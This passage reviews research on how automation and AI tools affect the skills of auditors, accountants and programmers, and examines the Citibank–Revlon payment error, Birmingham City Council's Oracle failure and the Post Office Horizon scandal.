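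Robotic process automation (RPA) raises a similar problem. It uses software "bots" that imitate what a clerk does on screen, such as copying figures from one program to another. For *Is RPA Causing Process Knowledge Loss?*, Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn (2023) interviewed seven people who build or manage bots in healthcare, insurance and other sectors. One said staff who leave everything to a bot tend to forget the process within six months to a year. This estimate is one person's impression, and it is much faster than the Finnish study could establish.

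The interviewees also described organisations losing knowledge that no one had forgotten. Once a bot has taken over, managers move the staff to other work, and after several such moves nobody on the business side fully understands the process. Some employees keep what they know to themselves because they are afraid a bot will replace them. The organisation could recover this knowledge by calling people back or by giving them less reason to worry about their jobs.

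*Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss* (Mirispelakotuwa, 2025), a later summary of this research, distinguishes knowledge of the order of the steps in a process, knowledge of the circumstances that affect them, and practical experience of doing them. Organisations keep some of this knowledge after they automate. A bot's instructions probably preserve the order of the steps fairly well, but are unlikely to preserve the experience of someone who has dealt with hundreds of unusual cases. Mirispelakotuwa was still collecting and analysing data from the main case studies in 2025.

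### Auditors whose software guides the audit

The software that auditors use supports the work of checking itself. Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A Big 4 Firm's Use of Information Technology to Control the Audit Process*, read internal documents and interviewed auditors to study a new system at one of the four largest international accounting firms. The firm had designed the system in response to stricter regulation, and it led audit teams through the steps that the firm's methods and the auditing standards required.

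Most of the findings were favourable. Auditors said the system helped them do audits effectively, and teams talked to each other more often and at better times. The system recommended what to do but left teams a limited choice in how to apply the recommendations. Managers also encouraged teams to challenge the recommendations, which made the auditors feel more in control. This supports Zuboff's view that a system's effects depend partly on how managers introduce it.

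Sutton and colleagues reexamined the same study in 2018 and took a less favorable view. They thought the system guided new auditors much as an assembly line guides factory workers. These auditors said they felt more capable, but Sutton and colleagues doubted that they were acquiring knowledge of their own. Experienced auditors found the system restrictive. Reviewers wanted to spend their time on the riskiest parts of an audit, but the system required them to sign off every minor document before continuing. The firm got a very complete record of its reviews, but its most knowledgeable people had less freedom to decide what to review.

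Both readings could be right, because a system can make an audit more consistent while teaching its users very little. To settle the matter, researchers have to test what auditors know without the system, as Dowling, Leech and Moroney had tried to do in 2008, rather than interview them about how capable they feel.

In *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, Axelsen (2012) assessed the knowledge of 19 senior auditors in three offices by interviewing them and analysing the transcripts with software that looks for patterns in text. Auditors tended to show less knowledge, both of facts and of how to do things, if their decision aid did more of the routine work, they depended on it more, or they had used it for longer. Axelsen considers this strong support for the idea that decision aids reduce skill. But how people talk about their work is an indirect measure of what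 they know, and auditors who knew less to begin with may have come to depend more on the aid.

### What audit firms say about AI

Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025), in *AI Use in Auditing*, asked 14 people how firms were dealing with these risks. Seven were audit partners, four were auditors or audit managers, two were technology specialists and one worked for a professional body. They said firms used AI cautiously, giving it narrow tasks, training their staff and generally leaving the tools optional, although a manager who chose not to use one had to explain why. At one large firm, more than 10,000 people in 14 countries were using a platform on which AI could do the first round of testing on a large set of documents and pass the results to an auditor for review.

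The interviewees did not think their staff were losing competence. Seethamraju and Hecimovic did not observe any loss either, but they acknowledge that the interviewees' view may be optimistic and that a loss could show up later. Their caution is justified because half of the interviewees were partners, who have an interest in describing their firm's use of AI as well controlled, and only one was an auditor below the rank of manager. The Finnish firm's managers would probably have given similar answers in 2014.

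One partner said that if a firm automates only a small part of an audit, the AI tool gets too little experience to work well, but if the tool does work that needs a lot of judgement, the auditors lose experience. The partner thought auditors could safely lose the skills for repetitive tasks. However, Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite research by Samiolo and colleagues which found that auditors need experience of simple tasks to use AI well on difficult ones. If so, a firm that automates only the repetitive work can still end up with too few people able to judge the rest.

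*Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI* describes the views of seven junior auditors in Sweden, who worried that AI might gradually displace independent thinking. Those whose firms kept encouraging questions felt confident challenging the AI's output. Where firms gave guidance only to new starters, that confidence depended on the individual. Dowling and Leech found a similar pattern with a much older kind of system, so managers' encouragement may matter as much as the technology. Neither study measured whether the auditors who felt free to object caught more errors.

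The cautious picture from 2025 may already be out of date. *Are businesses expecting too much of AI?*, published in February 2026 by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, described new pressure on firms to cut junior roles. According to Controllers Council's *Why audit firms are rewriting the role of the modern accountant* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April that accounting firms were using human auditors less and AI agents more for routine testing of payroll and revenue contracts. Junior auditors have traditionally done much of this testing, so they may get less of the experience that today's partners had when learning to audit.

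## Experiments and statistical comparisons of automated and manual checking

What junior auditors lose by doing less routine testing depends on how much they would have learned from it. Several researchers have studied this by taking software away from auditors, or by giving it to people learning a task, and then testing what they know.

### Auditors without their usual software

Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without help from their firm's audit software. Auditors whose usual software gave them little decision support listed more of the relevant risks than auditors who were used to more help. They weren't beginners either. They had about six years' experience on average, as Arnold, Collier and colleagues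 (2018) note in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*

Dowling and colleagues called this preliminary evidence, which seems right because the auditors were not randomly assigned to their firms. A firm that wants highly supportive software may also hire different people or train them differently.

Another comparison makes hiring a less likely explanation. Stuart and Prawitt (2012), whose study Arnold and colleagues describe, tested auditors from a firm with highly formal procedures and a firm with less formal ones. The two groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. If that firm had hired weaker auditors, they would probably have done worse on all four tasks, unless the simple ones were so easy that almost everyone got them right.

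McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) studied novices who learned a task either with or without a knowledge management system, which stores guidance for staff to look up. Those with the system did better than the others while they had it, but significantly worse once it was removed. An employer who compared the groups only while one had the system would have misjudged which could do the task better without it.

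### Software designed to teach its users

Arnold and colleagues (2023) studied whether a better design could prevent the loss. They recruited 67 insolvency specialists in Australia, who take over failing companies and decide whether to close, sell or rescue them. The specialists had an average of 21 months' experience. Over three days they worked through re-enactments of real cases, most of them with INSOLVE, a program that imitates experts' decisions. At each stage they made a recommendation, read the program's advice, revised their recommendation and explained it, and then learned what the manager in charge had decided.

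The researchers varied two features of INSOLVE. The screen showed 25 pieces of information either in alphabetical order or in a map of how experts connect them. Explanations appeared either automatically or only when the user asked for them. The automatic explanations started with definitions and moved on to strategy by the third day.

Before and after the training, participants arranged the same 25 items on a screen, placing related ones close together. The researchers scored how closely each arrangement matched that of 14 experts. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and anything above 0.30 counts as strong agreement.

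| Screen layout | Explanations | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | On request | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| Alphabetical | Automatic | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Expert map | On request | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Expert map | Automatic | 0.238 | 0.274 |

The map had the clearer effect, about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). The p-value was 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 1% of the time if the map had no effect. Arnold and colleagues report a p-value of 0.10 for automatic explanations, but that counts only differences in the direction they predicted. The more usual two-sided test gives about 0.20, which is weak evidence. Adding automatic explanations to the map made almost no difference.

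Even the result for the map needs some caution. Everyone in a training session used the same version of INSOLVE, and firms sent staff to whichever session suited them, so the groups weren't random. Nearly half of the final gap between the lowest group and the group that had only the map existed before the training. The analysis adjusts for this, but not for everything else that may have differed between sessions. Participants who had looked at the experts' map for two days may also have remembered it without understanding insolvency any better. Since everyone used INSOLVE, the experiment can't show whether the program itself made people less skilled.

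Showing explanations automatically is still worth testing further, because the Finnish accountants hardly ever opened explanations they had to request. INSOLVE gave everyone the same sequence of explanations, whatever they already knew. Mascha and Smedley (2007), in *Can computerized decision aids do "damage"?*, had argued for fitting both the feedback and the difficulty of the task to the user's experience.

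### Auditors who discount good advice

An auditor who knows enough to act on a warning may still disregard it because it comes from a computer. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working-paper version of Commerford and colleagues (2022), describes a test of this with 170 senior auditors from the four largest firms. The auditors reviewed an imaginary bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Their firm's evidence suggested the bank was overstating its earnings by $28 million. The bank had valued the property securing its loans using only the two most favourable of three price indices.

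Some auditors read that this evidence came from their firm's human specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence was otherwise identical, and so was the description of how reliable it was. The researchers also varied how the bank had reached its own figure:

| How the bank valued the property | Average correction, human specialists | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
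| Detailed market data, applied uniformly | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgement of loan officers and credit analysts | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

The difference in the first row is about 0.8 standard deviations, if the groups were of similar size. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. So auditors discounted the AI system mainly when the client bank's method looked rigorous, even though the bank could still bias the result by choosing which indices to use.

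The result depends partly on the exclusion of 29 auditors who failed questions about what they had read. With all 199 participants included, the researchers could no longer show that the bank's method changed the effect of the AI label (p = 0.16). It is reasonable to exclude people who didn't take in the case, but the result would be more robust if it held with them included. The experiment is also somewhat dated, since only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit.

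*Coping with Changing Skill Requirements* (2025) suggests one reason for the distrust. In its two experiments, auditors who felt their digital skills were inadequate discounted specialists' advice more when the specialists relied heavily on AI, and rated those specialists as less competent. The reaction was weaker among auditors who first affirmed their traditional skills. According to Gies Business (2026), they did this by writing about their strongest professional skills. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers add that discounting this advice made auditors accept more of management's aggressive estimates. If they are right, these auditors were unwilling to use knowledge they needed and already had.

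This distrust may fade with use. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which finance managers responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. At companies that used AI, managers moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from an AI system than when it came from a person. But these managers were being audited, and greater trust is an improvement only if the AI is right.

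People also accept bad advice from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If the advice in an experiment is all good or all bad, people can look competent just by being trusting or suspicious. To measure judgement, researchers need to mix the two and count both the bad advice people accept and the good advice they reject.

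### Warnings from a test that somebody else built

Auditors are also less likely to follow up a warning if they did not develop the test behind it. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026), in *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, gave 173 auditors a scenario in which a data test found a possible sign of fraud in a company's sales. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 54% of auditors who had developed the test themselves followed up the warning, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. The figure was 34% when auditors inherited the test with a memo explaining how the previous auditor had developed it.

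The memo takes little effort, and Li and colleagues conclude that it reduces the problem. But if the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between 26% and 34% is only about five people, which could be due to chance. The drop from 54% to 26% is much less likely to be due to chance.

This seems to support Naur's view that documents can't replace the understanding that a program's builders have. Li and colleagues' explanation is instead that auditors feel less ownership of a test they inherit. If so, they could have understood the warning and still felt less responsible for pursuing it. To check which explanation applies to its own staff, a company could ask those who didn't follow up a warning to explain what it meant.

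### Programmers who learn with generative AI

The best recent experiments on learning with generative AI are about programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. One group had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

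The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the total. Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so if scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the AI group would score below the other group's average. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

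The researchers watched recordings of 25 of the 26 people in the AI group to see how they had used it. The four who left all the coding to the assistant finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39% on the quiz. Seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who kept asking the assistant to find and fix errors did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. But the participants chose these approaches themselves, and the people who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able.

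People in Shen and Tamkin's experiment still had to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. An agent that edits the code directly removes much of that work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game and then answer questions about their own code. The students used either an agent based on GPT-4.1 or a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. Those with the agent built the game faster and more accurately, but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002). They could review each of the agent's edits and read summaries of its work, but this didn't make up for the difference. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

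The students then had to add features to their game without the agent. Those who had built it with the agent did slightly better, but only because they started with a more complete game. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for this, those students did worse than the others.

With the chatbot, students who knew more about web programming built better games than those who knew less. With the agent, weak and strong students did about equally well, although the weaker ones still understood less of their code. This should worry anyone who manages junior staff, because a manager who saw only the finished work could not have told the weaker students from the stronger ones.

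Both experiments tested people within an hour or two of the task, and neither had them review a long series of results with an occasional error. People learned less in both, so they would probably also catch fewer errors, and the gap on Shen and Tamkin's error questions supports this. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) still calls for studies that follow people over time, including experienced programmers who may lose existing skills.

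Everyday records can't easily replace such studies. Students score much higher on assignments they do with AI than in supervised exams without it, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that exams also differ in format, timing and stakes. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a study in which doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies found fewer abnormalities once they no longer had it.

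Auditors may differ from programming students because they work in teams and face penalties for mistakes. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters proposed two experiments in which auditors either estimate a bank's loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it. The researchers would then measure the auditors' motivation and, in the second experiment, the quality of their judgment on a different audit task. This would test whether automating one part of an audit makes auditors less careful in the next.

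### What happens in companies that use the software

Statistical studies of whole companies are mostly more favourable to automation. Many use reports that US public companies make under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Managers must say each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. They must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw serious enough that a significant error could get into the accounts. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

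Morris (2011) compared companies that had announced ERP systems between 1994 and 2003 with similar companies that had not. Those with ERP were less likely to report material weaknesses in both company-wide controls and controls over particular accounts. This fits the theory that shared software can enforce approvals and apply the same rule everywhere.

The software itself needs good controls, for instance over who can change it. Klamm and Watson (2009) found that companies with weaknesses in their information technology also reported more weaknesses of other kinds, and more misstatements, than companies whose weaknesses did not involve it. Chan Li and colleagues (2012) found that managers of companies with information technology weaknesses forecast profits less accurately. Faulty systems could have caused both problems, because many reports draw on the same data. But a badly run company might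 also have poor software, poor accounts and poor forecasts without the software causing the other two.

In the best-known study of AI at audit firms, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) used staff résumés to count the AI specialists that each of the 36 largest firms had hired. Where a firm's investment in AI was one standard deviation higher, its clients were about 5% less likely to have to correct their accounts after publication (a restatement). The data predate generative AI, so the finding is evidence about an older kind of audit tool.

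Law and Shen later analysed over 400,000 auditors' résumés and compared individual audit offices. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* reports that offices using AI gave more accurate opinions on clients' internal controls and on whether a client was likely to stay in business. Fedyk and colleagues found that AI lowered audit fees and eventually displaced some auditors, while Law and Shen found no change in fees and an increase in auditor jobs, especially at junior and middle levels. Their findings on audit quality are closer, but the improvement could be partly because firms with money to spend on AI also spend more on other things that improve their audits.

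Surveys add little to this, because respondents cannot report errors that nobody noticed. Half of the finance leaders in a survey covered by Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) said AI had improved the audit of their 2024 accounts. In a study for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS, 2026), 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could make errors or reach wrong decisions, which is compatible with the first finding.

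### How accurate manual checking was

Any comparison should also allow for the errors that people make without automation. Spreadsheets are a useful case because people usually build them by hand and check them, if at all, by reading through them. Panko (2008) reviewed audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using and found errors in nearly nine out of ten. Not all of these errors mattered, but some were large.

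People who look for spreadsheet errors miss many of them. In an experiment Panko published in 1999, students inspected a spreadsheet in which he had planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. The students knew they were looking for errors, so an accountant glancing over a colleague's spreadsheet would probably find fewer.

This makes returning to manual work a less attractive way to preserve skills. When the Finnish accountants lost their asset program, they went back to Excel, where even people who understood the tax rules could mistype a formula. A company may get better results if it leaves the calculation to software and has a few people practise on sample cases.

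### How software can reduce both errors and skill

Most of the experiments on skill test how a person performs without the system, whereas the statistics describe a whole company while the system is working. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a year. Its clerks do this by hand and make 200 errors, and a practised reviewer catches 60% of them. The company then installs software that makes 20 errors a year. After some years the reviewer is out of practice and catches only 20% of errors. One year the tax rules change and the software gets another 500 invoices wrong.

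| Situation | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Software in an ordinary year, reviewer out of practice | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| Software after the rule change, reviewer out of practice | 520 | 20% | 416 |
| Software after the rule change, reviewer still practised | 520 | 60% | 208 |

An experimenter who tests the reviewer will correctly find that detection has fallen from 60% to 20%, while a statistician who compares companies in ordinary years will also correctly find that the software has cut the remaining errors from 80 to 16. On these figures, the software still leaves fewer errors on average unless bad years come more often than about once every six years. The company would do even better if it kept both the software and the reviewer's skill.

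The example probably understates the value of skill. The 500 extra errors all have the same cause, so a reviewer who recognises one can find the rest, while a reviewer who doesn't know the new rule may miss all 500.

Many of the staff at the companies Morris studied must have learned their work before the ERP system arrived, and most of the auditors in Fedyk's data trained before AI did much of the testing. If Bainbridge was right about former manual operators, these companies benefited from both the software and the older skills, but later generations of staff might have only the software.

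### Selection effects and errors that nobody reports

ERP systems are expensive and take years to install, so companies that succeed may already have had better managers and cleaner records. Researchers often match each of these companies with another of similar size in the same industry, but this helps only partly, because they can't match companies on how carefully they are run. Audit firms that invest in AI may likewise attract safer clients or turn away risky ones. Studies that follow the same company before and after a change avoid some of these problems, but companies often reorganise their staff and procedures when they install new software.

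More seriously, these statistics, like any count of errors found, include a weakness only if somebody notices it and the company discloses it. For example, until 2015 the Finnish accounting firm could sincerely have reported that its fixed-asset work was in excellent order.

Rice and Weber (2012) checked how often companies report existing control weaknesses. They looked at companies that later restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported any weakness at the time, and that share fell over the years. Morris's result could therefore mean that companies with ERP have fewer weaknesses, or that they find or disclose fewer. The first explanation is plausible because software enforces simple rules well, but his data can't rule out the others.

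Restatements have the same flaw, since a company restates its accounts only after someone discovers the error. Law and Shen's result about clients staying in business is more convincing in this respect, because if a client goes bankrupt a few months after its auditor gave no warning, the bankruptcy is public whether or not anyone at the audit firm could foresee it.

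## Inquiries and court records on failures of enterprise software

Courts and public inquiries investigate errors that do enough damage. They can demand internal emails and question the people who used the software, so their records show how a check failed in far more detail than a company's annual report on its controls. Three failures have left especially detailed records: a payment by Citibank in 2020, the finance system that Birmingham City Council launched in 2022, and Horizon, which the British Post Office introduced from 1999.

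### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank was the agent for a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade*, which finally decided the case, describes a seven-year loan of $1.8 billion from a group of lenders. On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send them only about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent about $894 million of its own money, which repaid the rest of the loan three years early.

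Judge Jesse Furman explained how this happened in his February 2021 trial ruling. Revlon was moving some of the lenders to a different loan, so Citibank had to pay interest and then set up the old loan again for those who stayed. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Staff had to direct the principal to an internal Citibank "wash account" to stop it from leaving the bank along with the interest.

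Three fields on the screen, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, controlled where the principal went. The bank's manual required staff to enter the wash account in all three. The contractor who set up the payment entered it only under PRINCIPAL. The mistake was easy to make because the names FRONT and FUND don't suggest any connection to principal.

Citibank required one person to enter a payment like this, another to check it and a senior manager to approve it. All three believed that the PRINCIPAL field was enough, so the entry looked correct to the manager. A message then warned that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. It gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning didn't seem odd and the payment went ahead.

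This is an almost pure case of shared error. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if they have all learned the same wrong rule, they will all miss every error that the rule leads them to accept, and a fourth reviewer with the same training wouldn't help.

Staff found the mistake the next day, when they compared the bank's records and saw that the principal had gone out. The manager first blamed a fault in Flexcube, reporting that the wash account setting wasn't working. He apparently still believed in the rule after it had cost $894 million. The comparison exposed the error anyway, because staff could see that the money was missing without knowing what FRONT and FUND meant.

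It came too late to stop the payment, though. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate, but others refused to return more than $500 million. Furman ruled in their favour. The payments matched what Revlon owed to the cent, and he thought it would have been close to irrational for the lenders to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had sent nearly a billion dollars by accident. The appeal court overturned his decision in September 2022. As SDNY Blog explains, the lenders had received no advance notice of a repayment, which was one of the signs that should have prompted them to ask questions. The reversal doesn't change the account of how Citibank made the error, because it concerned what the lenders should have suspected.

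The record was available, since the manual contained the rule and the screen showed how staff had filled in the fields. Any of the three people could have stopped the payment, but they lacked knowledge of the rule. That isn't necessarily skill erosion, because they may never have learned it. Training would have prevented this error, but a screen showing that about $902 million was about to leave the bank would probably have caught it too, along with other errors that nobody had thought to train people for.

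### Birmingham's accounts

Birmingham City Council launched Oracle Fusion, a package for finance, payroll and human resources, in April 2022. It replaced an SAP system that, according to Computer Weekly, the council had heavily customised. The new system couldn't reliably match the council's books with its bank account, and the council could no longer produce accounts its auditors could check.

Those auditors, the accounting firm Grant Thornton, published a report on the project in February 2025. Birmingham City Council's *Notice of Public Interest Report* (2025) cites a 2014 act that required the council to hold a public meeting to consider the findings.

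Bank reconciliation is important to a council because it receives payments from a very large number of taxpayers, tenants and businesses, and its software has to match each payment to the right account. When the software can't, the council has the money but doesn't know whose debt the payment settled. It may then chase people who have already paid and overlook others who still owe money.

Staff at Birmingham City Council had to allocate a significant number of transactions by hand, according to a June 2023 report to its cabinet described in Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation*. An insider said that by January 2023 the council could not give an accurate account of its spending. By the end of 2023, the council had a backlog of 70,000 errors between its cash records and its bank accounts, according to Audit Reform Lab, a research group at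 the University of Sheffield. One councillor put uncollected business rates at £141 million at a budget meeting, Computer Weekly reported, although some of that would have gone uncollected with any software.

The council had also lost part of its audit trail. The logging of who had changed what, which helps to detect fraud, was switched off for more than 18 months, according to Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026), a blog article that draws on council papers and earlier press coverage.

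### Why the council launched it anyway

*Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m* reports that auditors concluded the council had not properly understood the risks of the new system. The council had planned to "adopt, not adapt", changing its own procedures to fit the standard software, but then customised the software. Novaknown reports that the council settled the design only two weeks before launch, and that nobody had tested four core parts: the main ledger, accounts payable, accounts receivable and bank reconciliation. According to The Stack, the council's software and integration partners approved the launch even though the system wasn't ready.

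Much of the problem was missing knowledge. The old SAP system had been customised for years, and it probably contained rules that nobody had written down for its replacement, as the Finnish firm's asset program did.

Before the launch, officials received a "red" warning that the system could cause late payments, failed debt collection and incorrect accounts, all closely related to what followed. The committee in charge approved the launch without assessing the test results or the effect on the council's finances. Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council* quotes the auditors' description of a culture in which "either bad news was not welcome, or officers felt uncomfortable to communicate bad news". Grant Thornton's Mark Stocks told councillors there had been an "optimism bias".

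All three causes were present, but the unwillingness to object seems to have come first. If the committee had acted on the warning, the council could have relied on its old accounts while it tested the system and repaired the reconciliation tool.

A formal approval can make an error harder to correct. Novaknown reports that in October 2022 the council signed certificates saying that its contractors, Evosys and Insight, had completed their work, although many problems remained. When the council later challenged the work, Evosys produced the certificates. Little is public about the contractors' side of this, because the council commissioned a separate report on its suppliers and has kept it confidential on legal grounds.

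### The dispute over the auditors

Grant Thornton, the council's auditor, wrote the most important public account of the failure, but its role is in dispute. In September 2023 the council issued a section 114 notice, a formal declaration that it could not balance its budget. The notice cited Grant Thornton's advice about equal pay claims, for which the council expected to owe up to about £700 million. The Conversation later reported that Grant Thornton received the calculations behind the equal pay figure only in late November, over two months after the notice.

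Audit Reform Lab (2024) argued that Oracle was the more likely cause of the council's financial trouble, and that the government should let the council spread the cost over a longer period instead of making rapid cuts. Grant Thornton (2024) replied that the group's report was significantly inaccurate and misleading about its own role, and that its duty of confidentiality prevented it from sharing all the facts. The auditors believe Oracle contributed to the crisis but was not the fundamental cause.

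Councillors also asked why the auditors had not reviewed the new system before its launch. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that other councils install financial systems every year without involving their auditors and without failing on this scale. This is a reasonable defence of the usual practice, but it is weaker in Birmingham's case, where the project was a year late and had a red warning, unless the auditors had no way of knowing this.

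Both sides agree that the council lacked reliable accounts. They disagree about the causes partly for that reason, since neither can say with much confidence how large the deficit was in 2023 or how much of it came from the software. The council still had to decide what to cut, and residents faced about £300 million of cuts and a large rise in council tax.

### What it cost, and whether it works now

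Published figures for the cost of the system range from £19 million to over £200 million. Most of the difference comes from what people counted and when.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £19–20 million | The original plan, including schools and £1 million for contingencies |
| £38–40 million | The budget after delays to the first launch |
| A further £46.5 million | The repairs announced in June 2023 |
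| £109 million | The auditors' estimate of the total |
| £131 million | The budget after the council decided to start again |
| £144.4 million | The council's January 2026 forecast of costs up to 2027/28 |
| £216.5 million | Audit Reform Lab's estimate up to April 2026, including lost savings and weaker tax collection |
| £128.1 million | The cost of both attempts, as reported in November 2026 |

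The "more than £90 million" in the BBC's *Council's IT system-fix to cost £90m, report says* is probably the difference between the original £19 million and the auditors' £109 million. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* reports £171 million already spent and a possible final total of £200 million. These figures are hard to reconcile with the auditors' estimate unless they include wider losses. The £200 million equals the £131 million budget plus the £69 million of savings that the council had expected to make in 2023/24 and wrote off.

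The best recent figure for the cost of the project itself is £128.1 million, more than six times the amount originally planned. It excludes both most of the damage to the council's finances and the cost of schools, which were part of the original plan but not of the rebuild.

The council had planned to launch the rebuilt system in April 2026. In their second report, the government-appointed Birmingham City Council Commissioners called the programme stable but fragile. In early 2026 there was a 5% chance that the council would abandon it, according to Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project Data cleansing and resourcing issues*. In March, *Councillor slams 'lack of respect' over delay* (Brock, 2026) reported that the launch would be late. The system went live in August, and in November the programme director told the audit committee that there had been no "showstopper" faults. That is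 encouraging, but the council's financial year ends in March, so the system has not yet produced a full year's accounts.

### How Horizon produced shortfalls

Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches as self-employed people, often from a counter in their own shop. From 1999 they had to record everything they sold, received or paid out in Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied. Horizon used these records to calculate how much cash a branch should have:

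expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and entered the total. If the total was less than the figure Horizon had calculated, Horizon showed a shortfall. Comparing the two figures is normally a good check, because the cash in the drawer is independent of the software. But a mismatch shows only that at least one of the figures is wrong, and the Post Office usually assumed that cash was really missing.

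A fault at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how a shortfall could appear when nobody had taken any money. A member of staff was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again several times. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which raised the branch's expected cash by £32,000, and the branch appeared to have lost £24,000. Fujitsu later found over 100 similar duplicates at 88 branches. The Post Office had been able to correct most of them because it had its own record of the cash it sent out. For many other transactions, sub-postmasters had no comparable record to use as evidence.

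Sub-postmasters could look up only the last few weeks of transactions at their own branches. Fujitsu had the full archive and the list of known faults, which sub-postmasters couldn't see. Fujitsu could also change branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office long denied this.

Horizon also gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a shortfall. To start the next accounting period, they had to pay the difference or accept it as a debt. They could call a helpline, but staff told many of them that nobody else was having the same problem. Mr Justice Fraser ruled in 2019 that their contract made them liable only for losses they had caused through carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office left it to them to prove that a shortfall was not their fault.

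Some sub-postmasters couldn't pay the shortfall, or feared losing their branch, and declared cash that wasn't there. This was the crime of false accounting, even if the shortfall had never been real. In England and Wales the Post Office could then investigate and prosecute the case itself. It charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

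### What the Post Office knew

Some of the Post Office's managers and lawyers probably believed that Horizon was reliable. But Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in July 2025 that a number of senior and more junior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still insisted that Horizon's data were accurate.

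In autumn 2010, for example, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault in Horizon that had affected about 60 branches and could make a branch's books appear to balance when they didn't. According to the meeting notes, they were concerned that branches would lose confidence in Horizon if the fault became widely known, and that it could affect court cases where branches disputed its data. That October the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey who blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000. The Post Office did not tell her lawyers about the fault. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

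In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known about faults in Horizon and had failed to tell the courts. Lawyers for the convicted sub-postmasters did not see this advice until 2020. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single ruling, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more.

Horizon is therefore mainly a case of concealment, because the record existed but the sub-postmasters couldn't get access to it. Fujitsu's engineers knew about many of the faults, and some people at the Post Office knew about some of them. The sub-postmasters objected for years but couldn't force a proper investigation, and those who could have ordered one mostly defended the system. Lost knowledge may help explain why some investigators found Horizon's figures so convincing, but better training in accounting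 would not have protected Hamilton or Misra.

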